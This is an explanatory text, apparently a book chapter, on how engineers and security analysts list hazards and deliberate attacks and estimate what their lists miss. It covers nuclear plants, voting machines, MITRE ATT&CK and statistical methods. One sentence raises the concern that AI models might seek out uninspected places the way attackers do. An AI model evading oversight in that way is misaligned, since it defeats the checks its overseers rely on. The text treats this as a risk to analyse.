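The 2014 study used four panels, one each for the core's internal parts and piping, the pressure vessel, concrete structures, and electrical cables. The first panel removed repeats from more than 3,000 scored combinations, leaving 1,020. For example, one kind of stainless steel beside a weld had appeared 17 times with identical scores. Only 57 of the 1,020 combinations scored low on knowledge, and 27 of those also scored high on susceptibility. All 27 involved heavily irradiated parts inside the core, including high-strength bolts.

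The concrete panel added a fourth score for structural significance, which supplied some of the missing information about consequences. The panel ranked radiation damage to concrete as the most important mechanism for the containment, mainly because there was so little data on it.

The cable panel's results show how a scored table can mislead. The panel gave every combination a knowledge score of 2 or 3, which suggests that no large gaps remained, but it also wrote that little was known about cables that stay wet for years. The table omitted part of this gap because the panel had left wet conditions out of its study of instrument and control cables. The cable findings still guide research. *Addressing Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment (EMDA) Knowledge Gaps for Continued Use* (Fifield, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports to the NRC on work to close the knowledge gaps.

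### Gathering and weighting judgments

In structured expert elicitation, the organisers fix the questions and the procedure in advance, and the experts record their reasons. The 2007 panel held seven week-long meetings, where members studied drawings, materials and operating records. They then scored alone and discussed the differences, after which they could change their scores. The NRC published all 1,224 pages of scores for pressurized water reactors, so a reviewer can check whether a high score rests on a plant failure or on one laboratory test.

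Private scoring makes it harder for a senior member to sway the rest. But the members had already talked for weeks and knew the same literature, so their eight similar scores are much weaker evidence than similar scores from eight independent people would be.

Each score counted equally in the average, although members could decline to score a mechanism they did not know well. Some organisers instead weight experts by their performance on *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. In the best-known scheme, which Roger Cooke developed at TU Delft, experts answer with ranges. If each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, about nine in ten should contain it. A well-calibrated expert would get four or fewer right out of ten only about once in 7,000 times, so an expert who scores that low is almost certainly overconfident and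 gets little or no weight. Among accurate experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because very wide ranges give little information.

Failure records could not show whether the members' scores from 0 to 3 were too cautious or too bold, because nobody stated what fraction of the components with a susceptibility of 2 should fail. When experts give probabilities instead, others can measure their errors.

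Calibration questions need known answers, so they usually concern things that have already happened. An expert who judges these well may still be poor at judging what has never happened, and direct evidence of how well experts do this accumulates very slowly. In NUREG-1829, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a panel of experts estimate how often reactor pipes break. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, has since reviewed that study in light of nearly two decades of further operation. But large breaks, like core melts, are so rare that going that long without one would hardly distinguish good experts from bad ones.

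The history of reactor materials gives reason for caution. The original designers allowed for general corrosion, fatigue and embrittlement of the pressure vessel, but many kinds of local corrosion later surprised the industry. Remedies for earlier problems caused some of the later damage.

### Whether later experience bore the panels out

By 2014, researchers had found voids in baffle bolts from commercial reactors. This supports the 2007 panel's concern about swelling, although voids alone are not enough swelling to do harm. Some other concerns had eased. The 2007 report suggested that an assessment of this kind might predict cracking in Alloy 690, which was replacing the crack-prone Alloy 600, but in 2014 the panel on internal parts and piping expected very little cracking in Alloy 690 as long as plants controlled their water chemistry.

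The 2014 panel again gave high scores to radiation damage inside the core, but this is weak confirmation because four of its nine members had also served in 2007, according to the NRC's list. The concrete panel ranked alkali-silica reaction, which makes concrete expand and crack, partly because it had already appeared at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, so that ranking cannot count as a successful prediction.

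A stronger test would compare the 2007 colours with the components that failed afterwards. The result would need careful interpretation, because inspectors examine red components more closely and so find more damage there. Prevention has the opposite effect. If a warning leads the owners to replace a bolt before it cracks, the warning looks like a false alarm in the failure record. The NRC used the 2007 findings when it revised its guidance on ageing plants in 2010, so some of the evidence for judging the panel may never appear. Failures in components the panel coloured green, or by mechanisms it did not list, would be easier to interpret.

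## Cataloguing deliberate attacks

Engineers who rank corrosion or screen out meteorites can assume that nobody chooses where a failure will happen. For example, a weld doesn't become more likely to crack because inspectors decided to ignore it. But burglars, terrorists and hackers look for places that nobody inspects, and some AI developers now ask whether their own models might do the same.

### Why rarity is a poor reason for exclusion

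Suppose a warehouse has two gates and a drainage tunnel. Past intruders used the tunnel in one attempt out of 1,000, so the analysts exclude it. The owners post guards at the gates, who stop 95% of the people who try to get past them. If future intruders choose their routes as past ones did, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.05

But an intruder who learns that the tunnel is unguarded will use it and succeed every time. The analysts' figure of one in 1,000 was correct until the owners acted on it.

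A common formula for the risk of terrorism has this weakness. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature mostly defines the risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence. Analysts often multiply the three, taking threat as the probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability that it succeeds, and consequence as the damage. For the tunnel, the threat is tiny and the vulnerability is 1, so the product is small only if the threat stays tiny after the guards have taken up their posts.

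*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) warns that methods based on this formula can misdirect money spent on protecting US infrastructure. In a later exchange with Ezell, an advocate of probabilistic methods, Brown and Cox added that attackers often know things defenders do not (*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, 2011). An expert cannot give a valid probability for an attacker's decision when it depends on information the expert lacks.

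This does not make every attack equally plausible, because attackers have limits too. Analysts can ask what an attack would require:

- *Capability.* Can any likely attacker obtain the skills, equipment and information?
- *Cost.* How much money and how many people would the attack take, compared with other ways of doing the same damage?
- *Opportunity.* Can the attacker get close enough, for long enough?
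- *Detectability.* Would somebody notice the preparations or the attack in time to stop it?

The tunnel stays on the list under all four. The analysts might rule out a helicopter landing on the roof because it is expensive and loud, and because the tunnel leads to the same goods. If the owners seal the tunnel, the last reason no longer holds. Analysts therefore have to review the excluded attacks whenever the defences change or equipment becomes cheaper or easier to buy.

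### The design basis threat for nuclear plants

A design basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to withstand, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC wrote the first one for US nuclear power plants in the late 1970s. It resembles Germany's rule on aircraft crashes in that the regulator specifies what the plant must withstand and the owners design for it. The owners do not have to be able to stop any stronger attackers on their own.

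The NRC revised the description in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the NRC had decided what to include. Its public report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), does not list the weapons or the number of attackers.

The NRC's threat specialists used a screening procedure that they had begun to develop in 1999. They first dropped any weapon or tactic that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each of the rest, they considered who had used it, in what kind of country, how often, and against what sort of target, as well as how easily terrorists could buy it. They also considered how easily it could be detected. For example, they decided against a larger number of attackers because a larger group would be more likely to be discovered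 before it could act.

Cataloguing deliberate attacks depends largely on which methods attackers have already used, which can delay an entry for years. The NRC added vehicle bombs only after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. A truck bomb had killed 241 US service members in Beirut ten years earlier. Even under the later screening procedure, the Beirut attack might have counted for less because Lebanon was in a civil war.

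In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons, and to the assumption that an employee might violently help the attackers. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. For all 65 sites, that comes to between $65 million and $455 million.

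The specialists then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons. They kept the threat of a violent employee and one weapon that terrorists had used around the world since the 1970s. The five commissioners who head the NRC made the final decision and voted to remove that weapon and one other.

The record of the commission's decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons. One commissioner wrote that they were typical of an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule, written with a possible Cuban attack on Florida in mind, exempts plants from defending against such an enemy. Another commissioner accepted that the weapons had become more likely to be used, but wanted the staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably be expected to resist them.

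GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but objected that the specialists had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. GAO thought this made it look as though they had considered what the industry found feasible instead of what terrorists could do. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what is unreasonable to ask of private guards. Danielle Brian of the advocacy group POGO went further than GAO had, telling Congress that the audit showed "inappropriate influence" by the industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

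NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. They said the agency had asked for comments before finishing the analysis, to move faster after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing it first. The NRC also argued that detailed criteria would unduly restrict the commissioners, and that their written votes explained the decisions well enough. GAO answered that it wanted only general criteria. It added that threat analysis never really ends, so the same specialists would still be dealing with the industry while they worked.

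The need for speed explains the order of events, but it does not justify the exclusions. The specialists said they dropped some weapons because terrorists had rarely used them despite their wide availability, which is also the argument for ignoring the tunnel. If attackers have long had access to a weapon without using it, that is some evidence that they do not want it, but they may turn to it once the plants can resist the others. The Department of Energy's own design basis threat included some weapons that the NRC left out, although both agencies were protecting against the release of radioactive material.

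A design basis threat also combines a judgement about whether an attack could happen with a decision about whether plants must defend against it. Once the NRC lists a weapon, every plant has to pay for a defence against it, so anyone who objects to the cost has a reason to dispute the evidence. The commission left out attacks from the air because it considered them mainly the government's responsibility. That may be sensible, but it has no bearing on whether such an attack could happen. A catalogue can still list the attack, note that the plant does not defend against it, and explain who does and how.

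The tests have the same limits as the list. In the NRC's exercises, mock attackers try to reach vital equipment but may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant that stops them has shown it can resist the listed attack, but the exercise cannot reveal a weapon missing from the list. It can reveal other omissions, as at one site where inspectors found that the owner had left the control room and the spent fuel pool off its own list of targets. The commission had also approved an option under which plants that do well can volunteer to face stronger mock attackers.

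Congress also added candidates through a 2005 law that required the NRC to consider 12 factors in its next revision, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that one change then under consideration was to add a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault. Analysts of natural hazards have to search for such combinations because storms and floods can share a cause, whereas attackers can combine events deliberately.

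### Attacks on voting machines

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, used a different method to catalogue attacks on electronic voting. In 2005 it convened a task force, mostly of computer scientists and security specialists, to study three kinds of voting machine. One kind recorded votes only electronically, another also printed a paper record for the voter to check, and the third scanned paper ballots.

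The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006) describes how a task force catalogued attacks on voting systems. The task force listed possible attacks, ranked them by difficulty for the attacker, and then worked out how much harder each would become under various defences. It collected more than 120 threats in nine categories, including corrupt software, attacks on the servers that add up the votes, corrupt poll workers and vote buying. It did not require evidence that an attack had already happened to include it.

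The task force measured difficulty by the number of *informed participants*, the people who would have to know enough about the plot to be able to expose it. This avoids estimating how likely anyone is to try. The reasoning is that large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If each of n participants independently has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that it comes out is

1 − 0.99^n

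The following comparison uses invented numbers. In a close election for governor, the attackers need to change 50,000 votes across the state:

| Attack | Informed participants | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Poll workers change 50 votes each | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Staff at one company that programs machines for the whole state install corrupt software | 3 | 3% |
| The same, but counties program their own machines and the attackers need one person in each of 20 | 20 | 18% |
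| The company's staff install corrupt software, and others alter the paper records at 1,000 polling places | 1,003 | Over 99.9% |

The software attack needs far fewer people because a few programmers can affect machines everywhere. The task force likewise concluded that, on real machines, corrupt software is the least difficult way to change the result of a close statewide election. The last two rows show why it recommended that no single company program machines for many jurisdictions, and that officials routinely compare paper records with the electronic count. Without that comparison, the attackers don't have to alter the paper records, and the attack again needs only three people. Of the 26 states that required paper records, only 12 required regular audits.

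The count leaves out skill, money and access. Three programmers with the right jobs may be harder to recruit than 30 people willing to sell their votes, but the count ranks the programmers' attack as easier. The ranking also depends on the attackers' aim. Two corrupt poll workers might be enough to change the result in a small town, and someone who only wanted to disrupt the voting might prefer to disable machines.

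In July 2006 *Computerworld* quoted a critic, Michael Shamos, as saying that the study's "fundamental premise" was that it is easy to rig a machine and throw an election. Lazarus, the study's principal investigator, replied in *The Real Scoop on Security of E-voting* (2006) that this was a result of the analysis. Lazarus's argument is stronger, because the same method would have given a higher number if every county had programmed its own machines. But the result still depended on the choice of metric, and one based on technical skill might have ranked the software attacks as more difficult.

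The study's outside review, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was extensive but less independent than it appears. Two of the institute's scientists sat on the task force, and its staff supplied some of the attacks. Their contributions probably improved the list, but a review by people who helped write it does not count as validation.

Listing attacks also helped the task force identify accidental failures. Most things an attacker might do to a voting machine can also happen by mistake, and programming errors and faulty equipment had already caused machines to lose or miscount votes. An audit that compares paper records with the electronic count can detect both attacks and accidents.

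### ATT&CK and the demand for evidence

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use, and ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI systems. ATT&CK sorts entries by *tactic*, the attacker's immediate goal, and *technique*, a way of reaching it. For example, sending deceptive emails is a technique for the tactic of getting into a network.

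*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) sets out the catalogue's design, and MITRE (2020) lists "Empirical Use" among the principles of its method. According to the website Trackr.Live, MITRE's analysts admit a technique only if its real use is documented, which excludes theoretical attacks. In practice the rule is a little looser, because MITRE has also drawn on security research into techniques that attackers seem likely to adopt.

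The rule makes the entries credible. A company that spends money defending against a listed technique can usually point to an attacker who has used it, which makes disputes like the one between the NRC and the nuclear industry easier to settle. Evidence of use also helps with ranking. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its partners analysed over a million security events to find out which ATT&CK techniques attackers were using. This is far more data than nuclear security specialists have, but it covers only detected attacks.

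The same bias affects which techniques enter the catalogue. MITRE can add a new technique on evidence of use only after someone uses it, a defender notices, and a report reaches MITRE. This can happen quickly when a technique leaves obvious traces, but one that leaves none could stay out indefinitely. A security team therefore cannot rule out an attack just because ATT&CK doesn't list it.

The entries are broad, which narrows the gap. A new program for sending deceptive emails still uses a listed technique, and defences against that technique may still work. The rule matters most for attacks that fit no existing entry.

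### How much evidence to demand

A catalogue limited to attacks that had already been carried out would have left out some of the most serious ones discussed here. Before 11 September 2001, nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a building. The task force on voting machines would have had to find a documented case of a stolen statewide election before listing the attack it considered least difficult.

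Dropping the rule altogether also has drawbacks, because specialists can invent attacks faster than anyone can analyse them. Each invented attack that leads to a new defence takes money from defences against attacks that really happen. A long list of speculative entries can also discredit the few that deserve attention.

How strictly a catalogue should require precedent depends mainly on how much harm an omission could do. If a new kind of fraud costs a bank a few thousand dollars, the bank can add it to the list afterwards. At a nuclear plant, waiting for a first attack could mean waiting for a release of radioactive material. The case for listing unprecedented attacks is therefore strongest where the damage would be greatest, provided that someone can explain how the attacker would get the capability and the opportunity.

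Compilers can also record the evidence for an attack without requiring such evidence before they list it. They might note whether attackers have used the method against a similar target, attackers have used it elsewhere, researchers have shown it works in a test, or the case for it rests only on argument. Under this system, compilers in 1992 would have marked vehicle bombs at US nuclear plants as "used abroad against guarded buildings". The NRC could still have decided that this did not yet justify new barriers, but the threat would have been on the list and reviewers would have known what to look for.

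## Testing a catalogue and estimating what it misses

People who read a list of possible failures tend to underestimate how much is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Some participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Others did the same with a diagram that left out three of these branches.

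When the three branches are removed from the diagram, the cars that belonged under them should be counted under "all other problems". Suppose, with invented figures, that people who have the full diagram put 40 cars under those three branches and 8 under "all other problems". People with the shorter diagram should then put 48 under "all other problems". In the experiment, people with the shorter diagram put far too few there. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students, although their work had taught them what else can stop a car.

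Later experiments confirmed the effect. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that the broadest problem was memory, because causes not on the page come to mind less easily.

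Kaplan and Garrick add an extra category for unlisted scenarios, but an analyst who estimates its probability by looking over the finished list will probably set it too low. A reviewer who looks for gaps by reading the same list will probably underestimate them too. Better evidence of what is missing comes from a second team that has not seen the list, or from incidents that its compilers did not use.

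### Two workshops at one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on a structured what-if analysis, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and none of them had used such methods before. Both teams had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

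Two of the researchers then compared the lists:

| | What-if workshop | FMEA workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because an entry on one list sometimes covered two on the other. More than half of each list was missing from the other, including serious hazards. The FMEA team gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further, including recording the wrong dose. None of the 12 had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all.

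Both teams also missed hazards that the clinic already knew about. The clinic had found from its own incident investigations that communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a key problem, but this was largely absent from both lists. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis.

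Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the task diagram, which covered only the work the service controlled. According to the earlier investigations and interviews, the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one organisation to another. A third team with the same diagram would probably have missed these risks too. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

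The experiment was small, and a longer workshop might have found more. The experiment also cannot show whether the lists differed because of the methods or because of the people. There is some evidence that people matter even when the method stays the same. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes two hospital teams that each carried out an FMEA of the same process. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams drew similar maps of the process but identified only a few of the same hazards.

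Most analysts never find out how much a second analysis would have added. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method.

### Seven teams at one ammonia store

The European project ASSURANCE produced a more encouraging result. From 1998 to 2001, seven organisations from six countries each analysed the same ammonia store. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and visited the site once. Some used a master logic diagram, some used HAZOP or similar methods, and others used checklists of possible releases.

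*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail but that every team found the most important hazardous events. An ammonia store is easier to analyse than a clinic, because a major accident there has to begin with ammonia escaping from a tank, pipe or loading arm, and the site plan shows where those are. The teams were also professional risk analysts. However, the project did not analyse human and managerial failures in detail, and the teams might have differed more on those. The participants also decided which events were important, so the finding does not rule out an important event that all seven teams missed.

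The teams agreed much less about how often the events would happen. The following are some of the estimates from the six teams that gave numbers:

| Event | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10^−7 | 3.7 × 10^−3 | about 25,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10^−6 | 5.8 × 10^−3 | about 1,400 |
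| Major leak from the feed pipe | 5.0 × 10^−6 | 2.1 × 10^−4 | 42 |
| One of the ten pressurised tanks ruptures | 5.0 × 10^−7 | 1.3 × 10^−5 | 26 |

If each team had excluded events below 10^−6 a year, one would have dropped the truck's unloading arm, while another, whose estimate was 3,700 times that limit, would have kept it. Agreement on the unscreened list is therefore weak evidence that two teams would agree on the finished catalogue.

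Some of the disagreement was about what an entry covered. For the feed pipe, one team considered 10 metres, another 50 metres, and the other four between 850 and 1,000 metres. The team that considered only 10 metres gave the highest frequency because it thought external impacts were the main danger. The entry "leak from the feed pipe" can therefore refer to quite different things in two catalogues.

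The six teams agreed more closely on the ranking. Four ranked the ship's unloading arm as the most likely event on the common list. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six teams ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely, but one team's printed figure for a burst pipe is lower. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each event would require instead of estimating frequencies. On that basis, it ranked the truck's tank among the most likely events and the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is.

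They also recall an earlier exercise of this kind, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. A reader of only one of those reports would have thought the figures far more certain than they were.

### Checking a list against incidents

Teams can agree and still be wrong, so *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* also compared two teams' findings with the hospitals' incident reports. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals had recorded 52 incidents involving these drugs over three years, 22 of which fell within the scope of the analysis.

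Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of kinds the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 79%. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses, and in two the prescriber had written the wrong route for giving the drug.

All nine missed incidents came from two missing entries. Adding "dose omitted" to the list would have raised the score from 13 to 20 out of 22, so the percentage depended more on how common the missing failures were than on how many there were. A HAZOP team would have had a good chance of finding that failure, since the guide word "no" leads directly to "no dose". The incidents happened before the teams met, so the members could have known about them, which made the test easier than predicting future incidents.

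The researchers also sent the results to 56 health professionals for outside review, and three replied. One of them, a hospital consultant, named important failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age. The other 53 may have been too busy to look, so their silence is not evidence that the list was complete.

Staff had rated all the incidents used in the comparison as causing minor harm or none. The test therefore shows how well the teams anticipated common mistakes, but not whether they anticipated rare, fatal ones.

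### Precursors at US nuclear plants

When accidents are rare, analysts can study *precursors*, events that would have led to an accident if something else had also gone wrong. Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that potentially important precursors receive the same kind of analysis as the accidents in the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC set up a programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

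Plant owners must report certain events to the NRC. A contractor compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of grid power or the failure of a safety system, and about 85% of the reports meet none of them. Analysts study the rest with a computer model of the plant's risk. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, they calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had happened and what else might have failed. If staff found broken equipment while the reactor was running normally, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised that probability while it lasted.

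For example, suppose that a broken emergency generator raises the core damage frequency by 2 × 10^−5 a year and stays broken for 96 days:

2 × 10^−5 × 96/365 ≈ 5 × 10^−6

A broken component counts as a precursor if this figure is at least 10^−6, so the generator would qualify. An event is a *significant* precursor if the figure is at least 10^−3. An older NRC annual report lists the damage at Davis-Besse, identified in 2002, as the most recent significant precursor at the time.

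NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 event reports, of which 24 passed the screening and nine were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor, a generator that failed during a test at the Waterford plant, for which the owner had issued no event report. From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. The NRC concluded that these precursors had revealed no new ways for components to fail.

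That is good evidence that the lists of component failures at US plants contain the common ones. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because familiar failures can combine in a way that nobody has listed. The analysts look for such combinations by checking whether other equipment was out of service at the same time.

The programme also relies on the models it would need to test. If a model leaves out the route by which an event could damage the core, the calculated probability may fall below the limit, and the event drops out of the study. The NRC partly guards against this by letting reviewers refer to analysts any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. The analysts use what they learn to correct the models. But the programme excludes reports about security, so it can't be used to check whether the list of attacks is complete.

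### Estimating the total from two lists

If two teams search for the same hazards independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and ecologists also use it to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose that one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 25, and that 15 are on both lists. The team with 25 found 15 of the other team's 30, which is half. If it found half of all the hazards, its own 25 must be half of the total, so the total is 50. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the hazards they share, the general formula is

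N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

The two lists together contain 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different hazards, so about 10 are missing. A larger overlap means a smaller estimated total. If the teams had shared 24 hazards, the estimate would be about 31, and the two lists would already include all of them.

The simple formula fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it divides by zero, and it tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. A correction that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951 deals with both problems:

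N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the same example, it gives about 49. The standard margin of error is about 10, so the number still missing could be between zero and about 20.

Potts and colleagues applied Chapman's formula to their two workshops, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated a total of 190 hazards. Counted the same way, the two lists together held about 110 different hazards, which suggests the teams missed about 80. Allowing for chance alone, the estimated total would range from about 140 to 240.

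The estimate is just as sensitive to what counts as a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would have given a total of about 150, and ignoring them would have given about 260. In the researchers' first attempt, which didn't allow partial matches, the two people comparing the lists agreed only moderately. Anyone who uses the method should therefore fix the matching rule in advance and report the total under a stricter and a looser rule.

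The overlap is also useful without a grand total because it varies between parts of the work. For the blood test itself, each workshop found five hazards, and four were on both lists. For scheduling appointments, one workshop found five and the other 13, with only one partial match. The formula gives about 6 hazards for the blood test and 55 for scheduling. The 55 is unreliable because it rests on one partial match, counted as half, but a third team would clearly do better to focus on scheduling.

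### When both teams have the same blind spots

Capture-recapture assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are much easier to find than others, and those that are obvious to one team are usually obvious to another. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this can affect the estimate.

Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, and each team finds 80% of the 50 obvious ones but only 20% of the 50 obscure ones.

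| | Obvious | Obscure | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both teams | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one team | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The teams see only that each has 50 hazards and that they share 34. The simple formula gives

50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74

The estimate is that eight hazards are missing, but the true number is 34. Most of the hazards that both teams found are obvious ones, so the overlap between their lists makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

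Hazards that neither team could have found do not affect the estimate, because the teams' counts would be the same even if the plant had another 100 of them. The clinic had such hazards. Its task diagram directed both teams away from communication with family doctors, so the estimate of 190 covers, at best, the hazards that people using the diagram could have found.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team starts from the equipment and the other from possible harm, each may find things that the other is unlikely to find, so the lists overlap less and the estimated total rises. This may have happened at the clinic, where the teams used different methods and one had three times as long as the other. The two biases do not cancel out predictably, so the clinic's true total could be above or below 190.

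To get the longest list of hazards, a manager should still choose two teams that differ as much as possible. But to estimate the total number of hazards, the teams should be equally skilled and search the same ground, so the manager has to decide which purpose matters more. In either case, the teams must not talk to each other before they finish.

When some hazards are harder to find than others, using more teams helps because analysts can compare how many hazards only one team found with how many several teams found. If seven teams report 60 hazards in total and 30 of those each appear on only one team's list, an eighth team would very probably add more. But even seven teams cannot reveal a hazard that their shared training doesn't cover.

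### The chance that the next event is new

A catalogue's owners may care more about how soon a missing kind of failure will occur than about how many kinds are missing. They can gauge this from a record of past events using the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

Suppose that a refinery has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into 60 kinds, and that 20 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

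f₁ / n = 20 / 200 = 10%

Here n is the number of incidents, and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred once. If any one incident is removed from the record of 200, the remaining 199 would have prepared people for it unless it was the only one of its kind. This is true of 20 incidents, so one in ten would have been a surprise.

The divisor is the number of incidents, not the number of kinds. Dividing 20 by the 60 kinds would give 33%, which is the share of entries that have occurred once, not the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind.

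This gives Kaplan and Garrick's extra category a better basis than a clean record, but the estimate depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. Six of the ten precursors in 2024, for example, involved faults in emergency generators or their supporting equipment. If those six count as one kind and each of the other four as its own kind, four kinds occurred once, and the chance that the next precursor is of a new kind comes to 4/10, or 40%.

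If an analyst sorts the events by the exact part that failed, the estimate doubles to 80%. Eight of the ten events are then single occurrences, including the failures of a damper controller, a gasket and a rupture disc. The only repeat is an electrical fault that affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. Neither figure contradicts the NRC's conclusion that nothing new had appeared, because the NRC compared the events with decades of earlier experience, not with the other nine from that year. Still, an estimate of this kind means little unless the analyst says how the events were sorted.

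The method also assumes that the future resembles the past. If the refinery changes its process, its 200 incidents come from the old process and may not represent the new one. The assumption also fails when attackers adapt to the defences.

### Software tests and unknown driving scenarios

Software testers can meet the assumption more easily than a refinery can, because they decide where the data come from. In *fuzzing*, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and monitors the results. Testers can sort the runs by the route each takes through the program's instructions. If 20 routes have occurred only once in ten million runs, the chance that the next input takes a new route is about 20 / 10,000,000, or two in a million.

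That helps the testers decide when to stop. A fault that lies only on routes nobody has tried would appear in no more than about two random inputs in a million. Whether that is rare enough depends on who supplies the inputs. That rate may be acceptable for a program that receives a thousand ordinary files a year, but a hacker who knows about the fault can trigger it every time. Many tools learn from earlier runs and favour inputs that look promising. This finds faults faster, but the inputs no longer come from one fixed source, so the simple estimate becomes less reliable.

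Developers of automated driving have a similar problem on public roads. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. A camera system might mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist and make the car brake hard. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for the unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, then change the vehicle to handle them.

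Good-Turing gives a rough measure of how complete a catalogue is. In an invented example, test cars drive a million kilometres and make 300 unsafe decisions, which engineers sort into 90 kinds. If 45 of those kinds have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next unsafe decision will be of a new kind is 45/300, or 15%. At the same rate of unsafe decisions, a new kind would appear about once every 22,000 kilometres.

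If the engineers fixed all 90 kinds without creating new problems, the rate of unsafe decisions would fall from 300 to about 45 per million kilometres. The estimate does not show how many scenarios account for the remaining 45. There might be only a few, in which case a few more repairs would solve the problem, or there might be 45,000 that each occur once in a billion kilometres, so that fixing any one of them would make almost no difference.

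The result also applies only to roads like those the cars were tested on. A million kilometres of driving in a dry city is weak evidence of how the cars will handle snow. Somebody also has to notice an unsafe decision before it can be counted. If a car passes too close to a child at night and no one records it, the scenario stays unknown however far the car has driven.

### Planting faults on purpose

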